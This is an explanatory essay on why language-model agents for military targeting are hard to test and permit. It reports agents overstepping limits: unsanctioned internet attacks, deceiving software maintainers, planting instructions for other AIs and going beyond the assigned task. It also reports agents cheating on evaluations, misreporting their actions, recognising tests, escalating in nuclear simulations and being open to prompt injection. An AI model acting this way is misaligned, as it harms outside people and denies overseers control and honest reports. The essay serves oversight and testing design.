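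Whether software reduces mistakes depends largely on what its buyers ask for. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and that AI that merely copies current procedures can speed up their errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. That check can be circular, because Maven also helps to assess strikes. If it compares the damage only with its own target record, and that record wrongly lists a school as a military building, it will count the school's destruction as a successful attack.

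To address some of these problems, a permission for a targeting agent could require it to show the date of every image, search all connected databases for conflicting notes, and keep a site off the list until a named analyst has examined a picture less than 30 days old. At Minab, such a picture would have shown the school's playground, its separate entrances and the walls between it and the base.

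## Why a language-model agent needs different evidence

A permission for a targeting agent could take the same form as the imagined wingman's, with named functions and limits on each, but the tests behind it would be harder to interpret. If a wingman makes 299 flights in varied and realistic conditions without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. The same calculation works for 299 runs of an agent, but the result is a worse guide to real use. The table compares an agent with the imagined wingman's mission autonomy.

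| | Wingman's mission autonomy | Language-model agent | Effect on the test record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A fixed set of commands to the aircraft | Anything its tools allow, including messages and new programs | A clean record covers only the failures testers looked for |
| Inputs | Sensor data and a short list of orders | Any text, image or file | Success on one task or wording is weak evidence about another |
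| Tested version | One program, which the air force can freeze | A model, instructions, tools and data, which different people can change | The record may describe a system that no longer exists |
| Simple monitor | Can check altitude, distance and area | Can check which computers the agent contacts, but seldom what a message will cause | More of the safety case rests on the agent itself |
| Hostile text | Decoys can mislead it but rarely give it orders | Text in a document can act as an instruction | The average failure rate does not predict failures under attack |
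| Recognising a test | Has little information from which to infer a test | Sometimes states in its reasoning that it is in a test | The record may be better or worse than real behaviour |

### Actions outside the assigned task

The imagined wingman's mission software can order a turn or switch on the radar, but it cannot send an email or write a new program. Testers can therefore go through its commands and decide when each would be a failure. They cannot do this for an agent that writes code and has an internet connection, because they cannot list everything it might do.

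The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

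Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). Neither percentage can be taken as a failure rate for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left material on a public site that later agents found and used.

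The agents' instructions also had gaps. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not say how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Simon Willison, a software developer, called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. The set-up did make the attacks easier, but in some runs the agents had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went outside the challenge.

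AISI had expected the agents to use the internet to download tools, and nobody was watching for anything else during the runs. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so runs once counted as clean may turn out to be failures. An aircraft that leaves its patrol box is much easier to catch, because its recorded position shows the breach.

Lesser breaches are common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tested in AISI's cyber evaluations cheated at least occasionally, meaning it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. An agent with a 12.6 per cent chance of cheating on each task would have a 74 per cent chance of cheating at least once in ten independent tasks. These evaluations were difficult hacking exercises.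 The rate for summarising supply reports could be far lower, but nobody can infer it from the hacking results.

### What time horizons measure

Testers of an autonomous wingman can vary the weather, altitude and number of nearby aircraft. A language-model agent at a headquarters might receive an intercepted message in dialect, a spreadsheet with a mislabelled column, or a question nobody has asked before. Its testers therefore have to sample from a much wider range of tasks, and the best-known measure of agents' abilities covers only a small part of that range.

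METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for tasks of each length.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it gives 80 per cent.

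The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, based on how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent can work unattended. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

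A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer, who can run the code and discard what fails. The same rate would be useless for deciding whether a building is a school, and 80 per cent would be little better. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

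A rough calculation shows how far apart these standards can be. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 24 minutes. If its success follows the same S-shaped curve against the logarithm of task length, its 99 per cent horizon is about 35 seconds. The curve may not hold that far out, so the 99 per cent horizon would still need to be measured. But a 50 per cent horizon of two hours does not mean an official can leave the agent alone with two hours of important work.

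METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. Because AI abilities vary greatly by type of task, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Targeting work is messy in this way because records conflict and the right answer may not emerge until after a strike.

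### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

An agent usually completes a task through a long series of searches, readings and commands. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so the agent makes at least one mistake in about 39 per cent of tasks. To get through 99 per cent of tasks without a mistake, it would have to fail on fewer than about 1 step in 5,000. Showing that by clean trials alone takes about 14,900 steps, which is the same as 299 complete tasks of 50 steps each.

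An agent's failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, so its steps are not independent. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case, an agent could fail at every step of 1 per cent of its tasks and at no step of the others. It would then succeed at 99 per cent of its steps and 99 per cent of its tasks, instead of the 61 per cent of tasks expected if steps were independent.

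Agents can also find and correct their own mistakes, which raises the success rate, or build on an early mistake, which lowers it. If the second of 50 steps retrieves the record for the wrong building, the answer will be wrong even if the 48 later steps are flawless. A wingman also makes long series of decisions, but its next position fix exposes a badly judged turn. For an agent, testers should score whole tasks and then find where the failed ones went wrong, because multiplying the success rates of single steps can give an estimate that is much too high or too low.

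### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The wording of a task can change a model's behaviour even when the underlying problem is similar. Recent evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

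On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw these actions described in words, and Payne gave each a numerical score, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

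Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the two cases involving GPT-5.2, a rule that simulated accidents replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one. No model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

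GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, in the games without a deadline to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic attack, in the games with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. But Payne had built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a tester who had used only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious.

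These results are a poor forecast of what a model would do in a real crisis. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner, so playing well meant escalating. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, and some prompts included a warning to the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style. That helps to explain the differences between models, but not why all of them used nuclear weapons so often.

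No human leaders played the same games, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95 per cent. People might also use nuclear weapons more readily in a game than in life. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. He adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

Models have also escalated in simulations with rules other than Payne's. Payne reports that *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same tendency in several models in simpler conflict scenarios. He also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All three studies are simulations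 and could share the same weaknesses.

For a planning agent, the sensitivity to deadlines is more useful than the nuclear totals, because staff will often ask such an agent for options "by 18:00". Testers could give it the same problem with and without that phrase and check whether the deadline makes its recommendations more aggressive.

### A newer model can be worse at staying within limits

An air force can store one version of the wingman's software and load it onto every jet. An agent's behaviour, however, depends on the model, its written instructions, its tools and the data it can reach. A test record applies to only one combination of these parts, and the supplier may change the model in the same month that a contractor adds a tool and an officer rewrites the instructions.

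The supplier may also withdraw the tested model. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. An armed force that discovers a fault in last year's tests can repeat them only if its contract keeps last year's model available.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and did not always report its actions accurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations,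 which OpenAI's head of safety systems did not name. The press accounts give no failure rates.

The same model was also less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence is valuable in an assistant, but AISI lists it among the causes of the July incident. An armed force that upgraded its agents because the new model finished more tasks could therefore get one that exceeds its limits more often. It would have to test again whether the agent stays within its scope, as well as how capable it is.

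Tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence includes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding tool. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that AISI used difficult challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access that seemed to be available by chance. Other models simulated the results of every action, so the agent could not reach a real network. Both findings may be correct, since an agent can behave well in everyday work but badly when it is stuck. A military test should therefore include tasks with no permitted solution,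 where the correct response is to stop and report that none exists.

### Monitors and hostile text

The simple monitor used in run-time assurance works for an agent when the dangerous act is as easy to define as flying below a minimum altitude. For example, a rule that allows connections only to listed computers does not have to interpret any text, and it could have prevented the attacks on outsiders in July. AISI is now adding such controls to the exercises that lacked them, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

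The rule does not help when the dangerous act uses a permitted channel. For example, an agent authorised to send supply orders might order ammunition to the wrong port. The message has the right format, goes to the right office and comes from an authorised sender. A monitor could detect the error only by working out the correct port, which is the problem the agent was supposed to solve. A second language model could check the message, but it would have its own error rate and might make the same mistake.

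An enemy can use decoys and jamming to give a wingman false information, and could redirect it with a forged radio order if the link were badly protected. A language-model agent has an additional weakness because its instructions and the documents it reads are both text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or file, and the agent may follow it as though its user had written it. In the July incident, an agent itself planted instructions intended for other AI systems.

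A targeting agent would read captured files, intercepted messages and public websites, all places where an enemy can put text. Handling 10,000 ordinary documents without a problem is weak evidence that the agent can handle one an enemy has written to manipulate it. OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra against attacks that succeeded against earlier systems and runs automated searches for new ones. These tests are sensible but, like a red team's attacks on a weapon, they do not yield a failure rate. Armed forces should therefore assume that some hostile text will succeed, and set the agent's permissions to limit what it could do next.

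### Agents that recognise a test

Testers normally assume that a system will behave the same way after the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, examined this assumption. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across varied tests, the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

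A test is difficult to hide from an agent that can inspect its environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

A test can also make an agent look worse than it would be in real use if the agent attacks a software project because it treats the project as part of a game. AISI has mixed evidence on whether the agents in the July incident treated their targets as real or as part of a fictional exercise. Testers who do not know the direction of the error cannot correct for it with a fixed discount.

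Wingman software can also behave differently in tests, but engineers can measure the difference by comparing simulated flights with real ones. Making an agent's tests more realistic helps only if it also removes the clues that let the agent recognise a test. Evaluators can remove such clues by building tests from records of real work. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in closely monitored use.

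### Where agents are easier to test

A wingman aircraft's software may also be a large neural network, as opaque as a language model and as hard to check after retraining, so the contrast between aircraft and language-model agents can be overstated.

Agents are also much faster to test than missiles. METR's standard evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice, broken equipment, faulty tasks and checks for cheating extend it to one or two weeks, but no air force could fire 1,000 missiles in that time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of runs suggests, because they cover only about 170 different tasks, with six runs of each. If every run succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3 per cent with fully independent runs, and 1.7 per cent if repeated runs of a task added no information.

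Language-model agents also leave a detailed written record, whereas a dogfighting network does not explain its maneuvers. AISI's staff combined automated searches with expert reading to reconstruct what happened in all 122 runs, and Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. The record has to include the agent's actual commands, however, because its own account may be wrong. Axios reports that models often failed to admit cheating when questioned, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* cautions that written reasoning may not fully show what a model is doing internally.

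Stopping a language-model agent is also usually safer than stopping the software that flies a jet. A jet that loses its software in a turn may crash, while an agent that stops halfway through a report normally leaves the report unfinished.

### What carries over and what to add

Much of the wingman procedure applies to a language-model agent. An agent that may only search four databases and draft a note is easier to test than a general assistant. Operating limits, retesting after changes and a named person who can withdraw permission are as useful for an agent as for a jet. But the limits have to be stricter, because an agent can find ways to act that nobody listed. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. The equivalent for a military agent is to forbid every tool and connection that its permission does not name, with separate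 software enforcing the ban.

The table applies these ideas to an agent that helps an analyst check proposed targets.

*Illustration only. The agent and its limits are invented.*

| Function | Limit enforced outside the model | Tests to add to ordinary accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Find records about a site | Can read four named databases; has no internet connection | Sites with no record, to see whether the agent invents one or looks elsewhere |
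| List conflicts between records | Works only on sites that an analyst has entered | Files containing text that poses as an instruction |
| Draft a note | Cannot send the note or change the target list | The same case with and without a deadline, and in several wordings |
| Report what it did | A separate program logs every search | A comparison of the agent's report with the log |

The permission should also list the exact model, instructions, tools and databases used in testing. If any of them changes, the permission should lapse until someone has repeated the relevant tests. Because agent runs are cheap, a team could rerun 1,000 stored cases overnight, though it would also need some new ones.

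Revoking the permission takes more than switching the agent off. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents' material was still on a public site. AISI had to work with the site's owner to remove it and to notify the people the agents had contacted. A headquarters would similarly have to cancel the agent's passwords, stop every running copy and trace the notes it had written. If the faulty agent had checked 300 proposed targets, analysts would have to check all 300 again before anyone approved a strike.
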